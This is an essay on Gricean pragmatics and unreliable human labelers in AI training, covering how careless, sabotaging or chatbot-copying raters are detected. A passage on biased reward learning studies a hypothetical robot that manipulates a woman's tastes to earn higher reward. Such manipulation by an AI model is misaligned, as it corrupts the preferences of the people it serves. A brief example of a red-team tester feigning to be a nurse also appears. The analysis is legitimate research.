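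The other two did fail to meet the maxim of Quality, since one submitted an answer she didn't believe and the other hadn't read the question properly. Their errors look like infringements because neither intended to mislead anyone. But Grice's wording leaves room for someone who violates a maxim quietly through carelessness, and Okuniene, writing about broken maxims in literature, explicitly includes speakers who don't realise they are breaking one. The developer is also in the same position as with a lie, because a wrong click looks normal and does as much damage as a saboteur's reversed choice.

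"Infringement" is probably still the better name, because the labeler's intentions affect what the developer can do about the error. Someone who has slipped wants to correct the mistake, so an "undo" button would help her, while a saboteur wouldn't use it. Without a correction, the developer has to assume the labeler meant what she clicked. In *Meaning* (1957), Grice observes that we take people to intend what their words normally convey unless we have a good reason to think otherwise.

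### When nobody expects the maxim to hold

Thomas's textbook also describes suspending, in which a maxim doesn't apply because no participant expects it to. An obituary can leave out the dead man's faults without readers inferring anything from the omission. Hong Kong Polytechnic University gives the example of saying "He is no longer with us", which nobody takes as a hint that the man is still alive. The university also suggests that such a speaker may not have departed from the maxims. The maxim of Quantity requires only as much information as suits the occasion, and bluntness may not suit it.

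Something similar happens when developers pay people to test whether a chatbot will misbehave. Suppose a tester falsely tells the chatbot that he is a nurse and asks how much of a drug would be fatal. He and the developer both know he is pretending, so the maxim of Quality is suspended between them. One could also say that he is cooperating fully, because the purpose of the test calls for the lie.

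But this arrangement doesn't include the chatbot. If the developer later mixes the conversation with ordinary ones, a model trained on the mix may learn that people who say they are nurses often want to do harm. For a learner without information about the suspension, the effect is the same as that of a quiet violation.

Groups of labelers can also have different expectations. eCampusOntario's *Pragmatics* points out that communities may differ in what they consider cooperative. Suppose labelers in one office think it rude to score anyone's work below 5 out of 10, so they give bad answers a 5, while those in another office use the whole scale and give average answers a 5. Nobody within either office is misled, but a learner that pools the scores will treat the first office's bad answers as average.

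### Teachers who don't know what they want

At the start of CIRL, the game proposed by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human learns exactly what her reward function is. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* objects that real people don't know their own values. It also objects to the assumption that they act rationally except for a particular kind of noise.

Some labelers have no opinion about the answers they are judging, and others have one that covers only familiar cases. Suppose a labeler says she prefers short answers, and repeats this when the developer asks if she is sure. She is thinking of recipes. She would want a long answer to a question about a cancer diagnosis, but such a question has never come up. She has sincerely reported what she knows about her taste, and the mistake happens when the learner applies her report to cases she hasn't considered.

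A learner may create the preference that it then learns. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* considers a robot that can start by manipulating a human, for example with propaganda or drugs. Whether it does so determines which of two goals she will pursue afterwards. A robot that tries to satisfy whichever goal she ends up with has a reason to give her the easier one.

Suppose a cooking robot can earn 6 points if a woman likes home cooking and 9 if she likes ready meals. It talks her into liking ready meals, serves her one, and receives a high rating. Her rating is sincere, relevant and clear. She hasn't failed any maxim, but the robot has influenced the evidence it is learning from.

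*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* gives three objections to describing the woman as having had a single goal all along: home cooking unless someone persuades her otherwise, and ready meals after that. On that description, the robot would technically be discovering her goal instead of changing it. First, she doesn't actually hold such a goal. Second, the robot still decides in practice which half of it applies. Third, the relative value of the two halves is arbitrary. Her behaviour would fit equally well if the robot counted ready meals at half their value, but they would then earn 4.5 points and it would leave her taste alone.

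A reader of *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* replied that this is a minor failing, since a machine can hardly be expected to work out what a person wants if she can't do so herself. That is reasonable when she is undecided, but weaker when the robot manipulates her, because it could avoid changing her taste without knowing what her taste was. To do that, though, it would have to recognise which of its actions are manipulative, and *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* points out that a robot able to do this wouldn't have the problem.

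### People who don't know they are teaching

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, reads the answer, and asks again in different words. The developer later trains a model on the conversation and treats her second question as a sign that the first answer was poor. The maxims apply to what she said to the chatbot about soup. But she wasn't telling anyone how good the answer was, so she can't have lied about it or declined to say.

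*Meaning* distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Spots mean measles in the sense Grice called natural meaning, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes as involving some kind of causal relation. If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. But three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang them by mistake. In cases like the bell, a person intends to produce a belief or another response in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention.

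The woman's second question is at most a natural sign that she was dissatisfied. If she asked again because her guest turned out to be vegetarian, it wasn't a sign of dissatisfaction. In that case the developer made a wrong diagnosis, which none of Grice's four failures describes.

Even a demonstrator who knows about the camera may not be communicating in this sense. Grice contrasts showing a man a photograph of someone being too familiar with his wife with drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make the man suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing tells him something only if he thinks the person who drew it meant to inform him.

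Most filmed chores are like Grice's photograph. A video of a man folding a towel could teach a machine just as much if he had forgotten the camera was on. A teacher pulling her foot back from forbidden grass is more like Grice's drawing, because the watcher has to see that she means it as a warning. The literal learner treats every demonstration as a photograph, and the pedagogic learner treats them all as drawings, though this comparison is an interpretation of Grice.

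People can also mislead a learner without addressing it. In another of Grice's examples, someone leaves a man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect him. Grice denies that this means anything in the communicative sense, because the detective isn't supposed to recognise the intention behind it. Similarly, a café owner might have her staff click on the café's listing every morning so that a recommendation system will rank it higher. The staff are planting deceptive evidence, but this isn't strictly a quiet violation of a maxim because they aren't telling the system anything.

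### Whom a paid labeler addresses

A paid labeler does know that she is giving an opinion, but she may be giving it to her employer or her reviewer. Suppose she thinks answer A is better but chooses B because it has headings, which her reviewer always prefers. If the accepted purpose of the exchange is to apply the developer's instructions, which don't mention headings, she has misreported her judgement. If she and the reviewer both understand the job as making choices that pass review, she has done what the job requires.

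Grice allowed participants to have aims of their own, but when people teach AI systems, it is unclear who the participants are. Grice considered basing cooperation on something like a contract between people working together, but he thought it fitted quarrels and letter writing badly. Labeling resembles letter writing in that the labeler sends off her judgements and may never find out what anyone does with them.

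Even a labeler who hopes to improve the model may not be addressing it. According to *Meaning*, what a speaker means depends only on her primary intention. If she tells someone a fact to get him to do something, the action she wants isn't part of her meaning. Similarly, a labeler may mean to tell her employer that A is better and expect the employer to use this to train a model. The model is then like someone who overhears a conversation.

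Speakers rely on what their listeners know, so an overhearer can easily misunderstand. Grice describes two adults who talk obscurely in front of a child so that the child won't understand. Labelers can exclude a model in the same way without intending to. A comment such as "same problem as yesterday" may be clear to the reviewer but useless to a model that has no record of yesterday.

Labelers who choose answers to suit the same reviewer can also all be wrong in the same direction. Suppose 70 out of 100 labelers prefer A, but half of those 70 choose B because they expect the reviewer to prefer it. B then wins by 65 votes to 35, and the reward model learns to score B 0.62 higher than A, even though most of the labelers think B is worse.

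### Many raters and no single speaker

A dataset can also contain contradictions that no labeler is responsible for. Suppose one labeler ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent and honest, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

If one person said all three things, a listener might reasonably suspect confusion, carelessness or a joke. Here, disagreement among the labelers is enough to explain the circle. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent it, because the model gives each answer a single reward and the rewards can't all be higher than one another. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split on every pair. The labelers actually split two to one on each pair, and none of them thinks the answers are equally good.

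An implicature requires a speaker who has in mind what the hearer infers. Pooled ratings come from many people, so no single speaker produced the contradictions between them. A learner that treats the ratings as the work of one cooperative teacher may infer a meaning from those contradictions that nobody intended.

### What Grice meant by cooperation

Whether a labeler counts as uncooperative also depends on what Grice meant by "cooperation". In *Grice's Cooperative Principle: Getting the Meaning Across*, Bethan Davies (2000) argues that linguists often confuse Grice's technical term with ordinary helpfulness, a mistake she calls "cooperation drift". In a real exchange she cites from an English department party, someone asks a newly appointed poet what sort of poetry they write, and the poet answers aggressively, "Name me six poets." The reply is unhelpful, but it fits Grice's theory as a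 flout because it clearly conveys that the question isn't worth answering when the person asking knows nothing about poetry.

Davies thinks Grice's theory really rests on rationality. Grice wrote that conversations are cooperative "to some degree at least" and seldom used the idea of cooperation elsewhere, whereas rational action is a theme throughout his work. She acknowledges some evidence for a different emphasis, since Grice later compared the maxims to moral commandments that depend on a supreme principle of cooperativeness. On that basis, the philosopher Richard Grandy suggested that rational speakers follow the principle on moral grounds. Davies is wary of making morality the main motive but admits that Grice never defined rationality precisely enough to explain how people choose what to say.

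Other linguists give shared goals a larger role. Terkourafi reads Grice as assuming that people in a conversation share some basic goals, and derives the Cooperative Principle from rationality and people's concern for their own and each other's "face", or public image.

These readings classify labelers differently. A labeler who rates every answer accurately but adds the comment "Did anybody read this before sending it?" is uncooperative in the everyday sense. On the other readings she is cooperative, because she serves the purpose of the task and the reviewer can easily work out what she means. A labeler who chooses whatever the reviewer likes seems helpful to the reviewer, but on the shared-goals reading she is cooperative only if passing review is the purpose both sides accept.

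On Davies's reading, a labeler who clicks at random because she earns a fixed fee for each item is uncooperative, even though this can be a rational way to make money. Davies is concerned with rational communication, in which the hearer assumes that the speaker intends to convey something and can work out what it is, and a random click conveys no judgement. On Grandy's moral reading, low pay might explain why she clicks at random, but practical advantage wouldn't justify it.

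Davies also argues that people can follow the maxims more or less closely, so a small shortfall needn't count as a violation. When people describe the cup in a picture of a white cup, a white bird and a black bird, they typically say "the white cup", although "the cup" would be enough. Some psychologists took this as evidence that speakers cooperate less than Grice requires. Davies replies that the extra word may help the listener find the cup, and that giving a little too much information hardly violates a maxim. Likewise, a labeler who checks four of an answer's five claims has followed the maxim of Quality fairly well, and Grice doesn't say how much evidence she needs for it to be adequate.

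Hu (2024), in *A socio-cognitive reinterpretation of Grice's theory of conversation*, objects to the common habit of treating every failure to observe a maxim as a refusal to cooperate. Hu argues that each kind of failure has different consequences for how hearers interpret and treat the speaker. An employer would make this mistake by firing a labeler for a slip of the finger as though she had lied.

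## Can a learner tell which kind of failure it faces?

A learner can sometimes tell which kind of failure it faces, but it needs more information than a rating usually contains. Developers can catch many careless and hostile labelers by planting questions with known answers or by comparing labelers' answers. These methods are better for finding unreliable labelers than for working out what went wrong, and the standard versions can miss workers who copy a chatbot's answers.

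### Elimination as a procedure

A learner could rule out failures one at a time, as Grice's hearer does to recognise a flout. It would ask five questions in order and stop at the first that settles the matter. The first question and the allowance for accidents are additions to Grice.

| Question | Conclusion | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the teacher fail a maxim? | If not, stop | The right answer, or other people's answers |
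| Was she able to follow it, and did she act on purpose? | If not, infringement | Her knowledge, health and language, and any correction she made |
| Could she have followed it without breaking another maxim? | If not, clash | The instructions, the time limit and the buttons on the form |
| Did she make her unwillingness plain? | If so, opting out | Skips, refusals and comments |
| Did she expect the learner to notice the failure? | If so, flout; if not, quiet violation | What she knew about who would see her act and what they knew |

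Suppose a labeler compares two answers about a drug dose and clicks on B, which is wrong. If the developer stores only the letter B, the learner can't tell whether the labeler made an honest mistake or chose the wrong answer on purpose. Suppose also that 10% of labelers are saboteurs, who always choose the answer they think is worse. A learner with no information about which answer is better should expect B equally often from honest labelers and saboteurs, so the probability that this labeler is a saboteur stays at 10%. If the learner knew that 80% of honest labelers choose A and 80% of saboteurs choose B, the probability would rise to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. But it doesn't know this, because the developer is collecting the clicks to find out what honest labelers choose.

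Recording the labeler's identity would link this click to her others, and recording her completion time would show whether she could have read the answers. If she took four seconds over two answers of 500 words each, and the form allowed her ten minutes and had a "skip" button, then neither the deadline nor a missing button explains her haste, and quiet violation becomes the most likely explanation. The last question in the table remains the hardest, because a joke and a lie produce the same click on a form with two buttons.

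Grice's hearer also starts from a failure he has already noticed, but a developer has to find the quiet violations before classifying them.

### Check items

A check item is a question whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in with the ordinary ones. Some of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues used a related device, the attention check, which tests whether a participant is reading.

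Suppose 10% of labelers are saboteurs who fail a check item 95% of the time, while honest labelers fail one 5% of the time. After a labeler fails one item, the probability that she is a saboteur is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 0.68.$$

After two failures, the probability that a labeler is a saboteur is 0.98. If she fails one test and passes one, the results cancel and the probability returns to 0.10. Among 1,000 labelers, a developer who dismissed people after one failure would remove 95 of the 100 saboteurs but also 45 honest workers. If he waited for a second failure, he would remove about 90 saboteurs and two honest workers.

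The number of failures can also help show what sort of labeler she is. Over ten items, an honest labeler will usually fail none or one, someone who clicks at random about five, and a saboteur nine or ten. If 80% of labelers are honest, 10% click at random and 10% are saboteurs, there is a 99.8% chance that a labeler who fails exactly five is clicking at random.

But this calculation leaves out the labeler who guesses because she doesn't know the subject. She would also fail about half the items. The developer could distinguish her by using check items on several subjects. If she fails half the items about medicine and passes nearly all the items about spelling, she is probably reading the questions but lacks medical knowledge.

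A saboteur can escape detection if she recognises check items, perhaps because the developer reuses them or because their answers are unusually clear-cut. She answers those items honestly and sabotages the rest. If she recognises every check item, she passes as often as an honest labeler, so her results should leave the probability that she is a saboteur at 10%, however many she answers. A developer who doesn't allow for this will clear her, since under his assumptions a single pass lowers that probability from 10% to 0.6%. If saboteurs recognise only half of the check items, they fail half the time, and one failure raises the probability to 53% instead of 68%.

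Workers who copy a chatbot can do even better. Suppose the dishonest 10% are copiers, and their chatbot gets 99% of check items right. If a worker fails an item, the probability that they are a copier drops from 10% to 2%, because honest people make more mistakes. A developer who dismisses workers for failing would mostly dismiss honest ones. This is a practical concern, since Velutharambath and colleagues cite work by Westwood showing that chatbot answers can pass standard quality checks.

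Harder check items wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer must know the answer to each one, and he mostly pays for ratings where he doesn't know what people prefer. A chatbot could get every drug dose right and still favour long answers where people like short ones.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that needs no known answers. It estimates the right answers and each labeler's reliability together. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe the steps:

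1. Start with a provisional probability for each possible answer to each question, and provisional error rates for each labeler. The error rates form a table of how often she gives each answer when another is correct.
2. Use the labelers' error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
3. Use those probabilities to recalculate the labelers' error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the fit to the data stops improving.

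Suppose the current estimates are that Ann is right 90% of the time, and Beth and Carl 60% of the time. Ann chooses A, and the other two choose B. If the two answers start out equally likely, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4,$$

so A has a probability of 0.8, although B won the vote. When the method updates the error rates, this question counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for Ann and 0.2 for each of the others.

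The method can even learn from a saboteur. If it estimates that she is wrong 95% of the time, it treats her choice of B as 19-to-1 evidence for A. It gives no weight to someone who is right half the time. It doesn't distinguish random clicking from guessing out of ignorance, but estimating the answers doesn't require that distinction.

The method's results depend on where it starts. The model fits the ratings equally well if we swap the right and wrong answers throughout and treat everyone who is right 90% of the time as wrong 90% of the time. Starting from the majority's answers favours the version in which most people are usually right, but the ratings alone can't establish that this version is correct. The method also assumes that each question has one right answer, so a labeler with unusual but sincere taste will look unreliable.

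Copying also breaks the method's assumption that labelers make their mistakes independently. Suppose five labelers each seem to be right 80% of the time. Two honest ones choose A, and three copy a chatbot that chooses B. Treating these as five independent opinions gives B a probability of 0.8. But the three copies are one opinion, and if the chatbot is also right 80% of the time, B's probability should be 0.2. The method then adds to the error by raising its estimate of the copiers' reliability, because they chose the answer it rated more likely.

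### Scoring labelers against their peers

Peer prediction also works without known answers. It scores a labeler by how her answers relate to other people's, and economists designed it to reward honest reporting. Counting how often she agrees with them doesn't work well. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic and honest labelers are right 90% of the time. Two honest labelers agree on 82% of messages, but someone who marks everything "not toxic" agrees with an honest labeler on 86%.

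A method called correlated agreement corrects this by subtracting how often two labelers give the same answer to different messages. The person who marks everything "not toxic" matches her peers as often on different messages as on the same one, so she scores 0. Honest labelers match 82% of the time on the same message and 76% on different messages, so they score 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06.

Copiers can beat this score too. Zhang and colleagues call a chatbot's answer a cheap signal, because workers can get it with little effort and it closely matches what other copiers get. Suppose A and B are each right half the time, honest labelers are right 80% of the time and the chatbot 70%, and their errors are unrelated. If all copiers get the same answer from the chatbot, the scores are these:

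| Pair | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest labelers | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One honest, one copier | 62% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

When copiers are rare, they score lower than honest labelers because the method mostly pairs them with honest people. Once they make up more than about 14% of the crowd, they score higher on average, even though they are less accurate.

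Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer put the questions to a chatbot and compare labelers only across questions to which it gave the same answer. On the questions the chatbot answered A, every copier also answered A, so copiers match one another just as often on different questions as on the same one, and score 0. Honest labelers disagree with the chatbot on some of these questions and tend to disagree on the same ones. They match 68% of the time on the same question and 53% on different ones, for a score of 0.15. The score therefore measures whatever labelers have in common beyond the chatbot's answer.

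In practice, a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the developer's copy won't match the workers' copies exactly. Zhang and colleagues had five language models label each question three times. Even when all three sets of labels came from the same model, two of them usually remained correlated after the researchers allowed for the third, so the strictest version of their guarantee didn't apply.

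A weaker condition did generally hold, as long as the developer and the copiers used the same model. Answers from two people who did their own work had more in common than answers from two copiers, or from one of each. This is enough for the guarantee to cover labelers who copy or click at random on some or all of their questions. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who works out her own answer and then blends it with the chatbot's, though Zhang and colleagues consider that unrealistic for someone trying to save effort.

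They tested the method on labels for 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They treated the original labelers as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters: up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a method scores an honest labeler above a cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures in brackets are for the worst tenth of the simulated crowds.

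| Method | Comparing chatbot answers | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.60 (0.40) |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.79) |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.89 (0.83) |
| Correlated agreement, allowing for the chatbot | 0.85 (0.77) | 0.91 (0.87) |

Allowing for the chatbot helped greatly with the preference data but only slightly with the toxic comments. In the worst crowds rating preferences, all the older methods tended to rank cheaters above honest labelers. But Dawid and Skene's method often did better when every cheater answered at random or gave the most common label. It also works well when copiers are few or use different chatbots.

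These results probably overstate how well the new method works, because the developer in this test used the same model as the copiers. If the developer doesn't know which model the copiers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest. The developer may not need to ask the chatbot every question, since half was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement. The models they tested are also old, and the method depends on people sharing something that the chatbot's answers lack. As chatbots get better at predicting human preferences, the method will have less to score honest labelers on.

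A low score also doesn't prove misconduct. An honest labeler whose tastes happened to match the chatbot's on every question would score 0, and so would a labeler who guessed at random because she didn't know the subject.

### How people tell ignorance from deceit

People face a similar problem when they decide whom to believe. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models how young children might learn the names of objects while also judging the person who supplies them. In the model, the child uses the name ℓ that an informant gives to infer the true name *s*, whether the informant is knowledgeable (*k*), and whether she means to help (*h*).

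$$P(s,k,h \mid \ell) \propto P(\ell \mid s,k,h)\,P(s)\,P(k)\,P(h)$$

A knowledgeable informant's belief about an object's name is correct, while an ignorant informant's is random. A helpful informant tends to give the name that will lead the child to share her belief, and an unhelpful one tends to avoid that name. A child who already knows an object's name can use that object like a check item to judge the informant.

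A simplified version shows how the child could separate ignorance from deceit. Suppose there are four possible names, helpful informants always say what they believe, and unhelpful ones never do. The child starts with a probability of 0.6 that the informant is knowledgeable and 0.6 that she is helpful. If she gives familiar objects the wrong names, the probabilities become these:

| Explanation | After one wrong name | After four wrong names |
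|---|---|---|
| She knows the names and is deceiving the child | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| She is trying to help but doesn't know | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| She doesn't know and is trying to deceive | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Even one right name from her would rule out the first explanation, because a knowledgeable deceiver in this version never gives a right name, while an ignorant person sometimes does by luck. A cleverer deceiver would occasionally tell the truth to win trust, but Shafto and colleagues left such informants to later work.

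Shafto and colleagues compared their full model with four published experiments on preschoolers. In one, by Mascaro and Sperber, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds always followed the puppet at first. After an experimenter told them it was a "big liar", about 77% chose the other cup. Three-year-olds went on trusting it. The model could reproduce this difference if younger children start with a much stronger assumption that people are helpful, though Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar". Eaves and Shafto (2017) later found the same pattern across a wider range of ages. As children grew older, their reasoning about intentions changed, but their reasoning about knowledge didn't change appreciably.

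The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the four-year-olds' choices. But Shafto and colleagues set the assumptions separately for two of the experiments, including the one with the liar, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Like the children, the model favored a majority over a lone dissenter, because it assumed the informants hadn't colluded. It would go wrong when workers copy the same chatbot, for the same reason that Dawid and Skene's method does.

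Children also notice when a teacher tells the truth but leaves something out. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, found that six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher lower if she hadn't shown them all of a toy's functions. Six-year-olds also explored a toy more widely if its teacher had left something out before. They still learned from her, but no longer assumed she had shown them everything the toy could do.

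A learner has to know what a full lesson looks like to notice an omission. In Gweon and Asaba (2018), *Order Matters*, four- and five-year-olds could tell a teacher who left things out from a thorough one only if they saw the thorough one first. A machine that had only seen people rinse plates for two seconds would be in a similar position to the children who saw the thorough teacher second.

Younger children can also take account of what a teacher was able to show. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon had 34 preschoolers rate teachers who demonstrated a toy with four functions. The children were more lenient towards a teacher who left functions out because she hadn't discovered them than towards one who left them out despite knowing them all. They had to infer what each teacher knew from watching her explore the toy. A learner would need that sort of evidence to answer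 the second question in the procedure, but developers rarely record it. The children still rated every incomplete teacher below the complete one, perhaps because the incomplete teacher's pupil learned less.

*Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration* (2026) found that adults consider both how often an informant has been right and whether her confidence matches her accuracy, while four-year-olds track only accuracy. The difference matters when a labeler is often wrong but says when she is guessing.

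Researchers have begun testing language models for this kind of vigilance. *Under the Influence* (2026) examines it in tasks where a model acts as an agent, and *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) examines it when users pressure a model. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) examines it in judging a teacher's intentions and, much like Shafto and colleagues, separates doubts about a source's competence from doubts about its motives. Even a vigilant model would need evidence about the labeler, such as her words, her record or her incentives, and a reward model trained only on pairs of answers and clicks has none.

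### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even unlimited observation wouldn't remove every ambiguity. Suppose a labeler always chooses the longer of two answers. At least three explanations fit her choices perfectly:

- She likes long answers and chooses what she likes.
- She likes short answers and always chooses what she dislikes.
- She has no preference and clicks on the longer answer out of habit.

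Watching her make another thousand choices wouldn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by her reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into her behaviour, or policy, π = *p*(*R*). The planner includes all her biases and mistakes.

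They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. A machine that acts on the wrong one could serve the person's real preferences very badly.

One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. Take any planner and reward function that fit someone's behaviour. Now reverse both, so that she wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the opposite way:

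$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A sincere labeler and a perfectly consistent saboteur with the opposite taste behave the same way, and their programs differ by only a few symbols, so a learner can't use simplicity to tell them apart. Dawid and Skene's method has the same symmetry if right and wrong answers are swapped.

The true explanation of a person's behavior may even be more complicated than some absurd ones, such as the theory that she wants to do exactly what she does. Unlike that theory, the true explanation would have to describe her biases exactly, including, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

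Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this argument depends on the programming language, because program length does, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable one. They also only conjecture that the true explanation is complicated, citing examples and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

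An obvious reply is that people work out each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone. They hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. One approach they consider promising starts by treating people as roughly rational and then adjusts to their systematic mistakes. (Milli and Dragan's example is a warning here, since a model that predicts people better can still be worse at inferring what they want.)

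A check item adds an assumption of this kind, that an honest labeler who knows the right dose will choose it. This lets the developer tell her from a saboteur when the question is about doses. It doesn't help with a saboteur who answers factual questions honestly and reverses her choices only on matters of taste. Asking her what she prefers may not help either, because she can reverse that answer too. Even sincere people give unstable answers about their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that these answers can change with the order of the questions.

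Grice's presumption of cooperation can also be read as a normative assumption. He thought experience partly justified it, since people learn in childhood to talk cooperatively and would find it hard to stop. He added that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies. But for a labeler who earns a fixed fee per item, a false rating is easier to give than an honest one, because she can click without reading the two long answers.
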